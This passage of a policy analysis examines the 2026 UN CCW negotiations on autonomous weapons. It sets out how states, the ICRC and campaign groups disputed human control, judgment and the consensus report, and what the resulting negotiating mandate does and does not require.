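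The British and Pakistani delegations could be describing the same device. For example, a weapon might contain a second program that blocks attacks near anything it recognises as a school. Britain would call the program a measure of control, and Pakistan would add that a person decided to install it. They would disagree in practice only if a state claimed that the program made a person's judgment unnecessary. The new order does not support that claim, because the judgment must still be human. The condition about determining compliance mattered more than the order.

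### Control over effects

Pakistan objected to that condition because a state could determine in good faith that an attack would be lawful and then treat its duty as fulfilled, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway agreed that a determination before activation would not always be enough. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care, which can mean reassessing the attack when circumstances change. Ireland therefore proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, and Norway suggested a version that mentioned reassessment.

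Singapore replied that the Irish wording implied constant human control, which it said would contradict autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the wording differently. It held that if the law requires a judgment at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. This largely answers Singapore's example, because the law is unlikely to require a new judgment during the six seconds a ship's gun needs to fire. But the law may well require one while a weapon searches for two hours, and a commander without a working link to the weapon could not act on it.

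Israel, by contrast, wanted the text to require less. It wanted to delete even the determination, which could imply that a person must assess each use, and to require only that the use comply with IHL.

The ICRC took a position between these. It held that users must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It regards this as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard. It agreed with several states that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. It also shared New Zealand's concern that the text should require people to act on their determination.

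These positions lead to different results in the hypothetical strike on the bulldozer. The commander decided before releasing the weapon that the attack would be lawful, which would satisfy the chair's condition if her reasons were good. She would fail the Norwegian version because, without a link, she could not have acted on a new judgment when the rescue began. A link would have saved the family only if news of the shelling had also reached her. For the ICRC, much would depend on whether a six-hour-old survey allowed her to anticipate what the weapon might hit. Under Israel's wording, the only question would be whether the strike was lawful.

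Delegates also disagreed about whether all the listed measures were required as a minimum or states could choose among them. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel proposed that measures "can include, where appropriate," those on the list. Norway praised the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording makes consensus easier to reach, but it also lets each state interpret the text differently.

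The chair's version no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others asked him to restore the reference. The ICRC also wanted to restrict targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A house that soldiers occupy is a military objective only while its use or purpose makes it one, and its status may change after someone has programmed the weapon. The record of the school at Minab became outdated in a similar way, although people chose that target.

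### The report of 4 September

The group adopted its final report by consensus, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair proposed stopping the clock, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

He presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he described a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict". The report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, and which measures are relevant. Measures to reduce risk apply at several stages of a weapon's lifecycle and are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

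The text lost a good deal of content in the last week. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version does not refer to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch also says the text narrows its scope from international law in general to IHL. The chair's phrase is somewhat broader than IHL, and Norway had argued during the session that similar American wording would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

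These summaries come from a chairman who had an interest in presenting a success and a campaign group that wants a treaty, and neither reproduces the paragraph on control in full. According to both, the report requires human judgment and some form of control, but it is unclear from either whether the listed measures are compulsory, which was the question the delegates had argued about.

The report's characterisation of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended it for. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood an exception for a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation, and a category of targets does not qualify. If a commander identifies a column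 of twelve vehicles and sends a weapon against them, the weapon may fall outside the characterisation, but it falls inside if she tells it to attack armoured vehicles in a valley. Even in the first case, if the column scatters and other vehicles mix with it, only the weapon's sensors can distinguish the twelve from the rest.

Turkey stated the same day that it understood the references to control and human judgment as adding nothing to existing IHL and as not requiring constant direct control. It also said that each "must" applied to a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, and noted that it is not a party to the first Additional Protocol. Norway had relied on the duty of constant care in that protocol. Two states that accepted the same report may therefore disagree about whether a commander has to be able to reassess an attack.

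### The Review Conference

When the March session opened, over 40 states favoured negotiating a treaty on the basis of the rolling text. By September, 76 states did, including a majority of CCW parties (70). Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria also wanted a negotiating mandate and told the preparatory committee that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

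Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It called human control important for complying with IHL but saw no need for new restrictions. It also thought each state should choose its own form of control. Turkey opposed any step towards a binding instrument. In a March report carried by ThePrint, Reuters listed the United States and Russia among the opponents of new binding rules. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain asked for one that would preserve the consensus.

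The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but nobody has promised this. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

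The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It reminded them that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. The director of Stop Killer Robots, the civil society coalition, warned that the delay put civilians at risk (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The new mandate goes further than the old one, which only let the group formulate "elements" of an instrument. But under the consensus rule, one party can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere. They would write stronger rules, but probably without some of the states that are building these weapons.

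### Quality of agency or only a human role

The December draft covers the people who use a weapon in more detail than any other official text. Comparing it with the three parts of human agency shows which parts states were willing to write about.

| Part of agency | What states should provide under the draft | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Testing, training, understandable interfaces, measures against bias | How well a user must understand the weapon, and who checks |
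| Deliberation | A human assessment of legal obligations | How long the person has, and how many assessments one person may make |
| Action | Limits on the operation; deactivation or an automatic cut-off | Whether anyone must be able to stop a particular attack |

The wording protects deliberation least. A state could comply while giving a legal adviser 30 seconds for each assessment, and a limit on the number of engagements restricts how often a weapon attacks, not how often a person must decide. Protection for understanding weakened in September, when the references to explainability and predictability were removed. Users can still learn how a weapon usually behaves by testing it, but they will find it harder to tell when that behaviour will change.

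These texts nevertheless require more than a person's presence. If states must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, somebody has to know how the weapon behaves and what is in the area. The person at the fire button in Article 36's example knows neither. A rule about effects can require real agency before release without using the word "agency", as long as states apply the rule to each attack rather than once to a whole class of weapons.

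The rule does not cover that person at the button, though, because the draft applies to weapons that attack without an operator's intervention, and pressing a button is an intervention. The July 2024 version had closed this gap by including weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this wording as a defence against bad-faith readings, but the wording was gone by December 2025. During the final session, Nigeria asked for wording to ensure that indirect control could not mean nominal or ineffective involvement, and Bangladesh worried that human involvement might become merely procedural.

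Decision-support software falls further outside the rules from Geneva, because it is not an autonomous weapon under any of these definitions. Those rules would not have applied to the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, or to the staff who approved the school at Minab as a target, though general IHL did. SIPRI notes that governments discuss such software mainly in the UN General Assembly, in the Security Council and at a series of summits on responsible military AI. During its new mandate, the expert group could restore the 2024 wording on nominal input, which would bring a weapon with a token operator under the same rules as one with no operator. Targeting software would still need a separate instrument.
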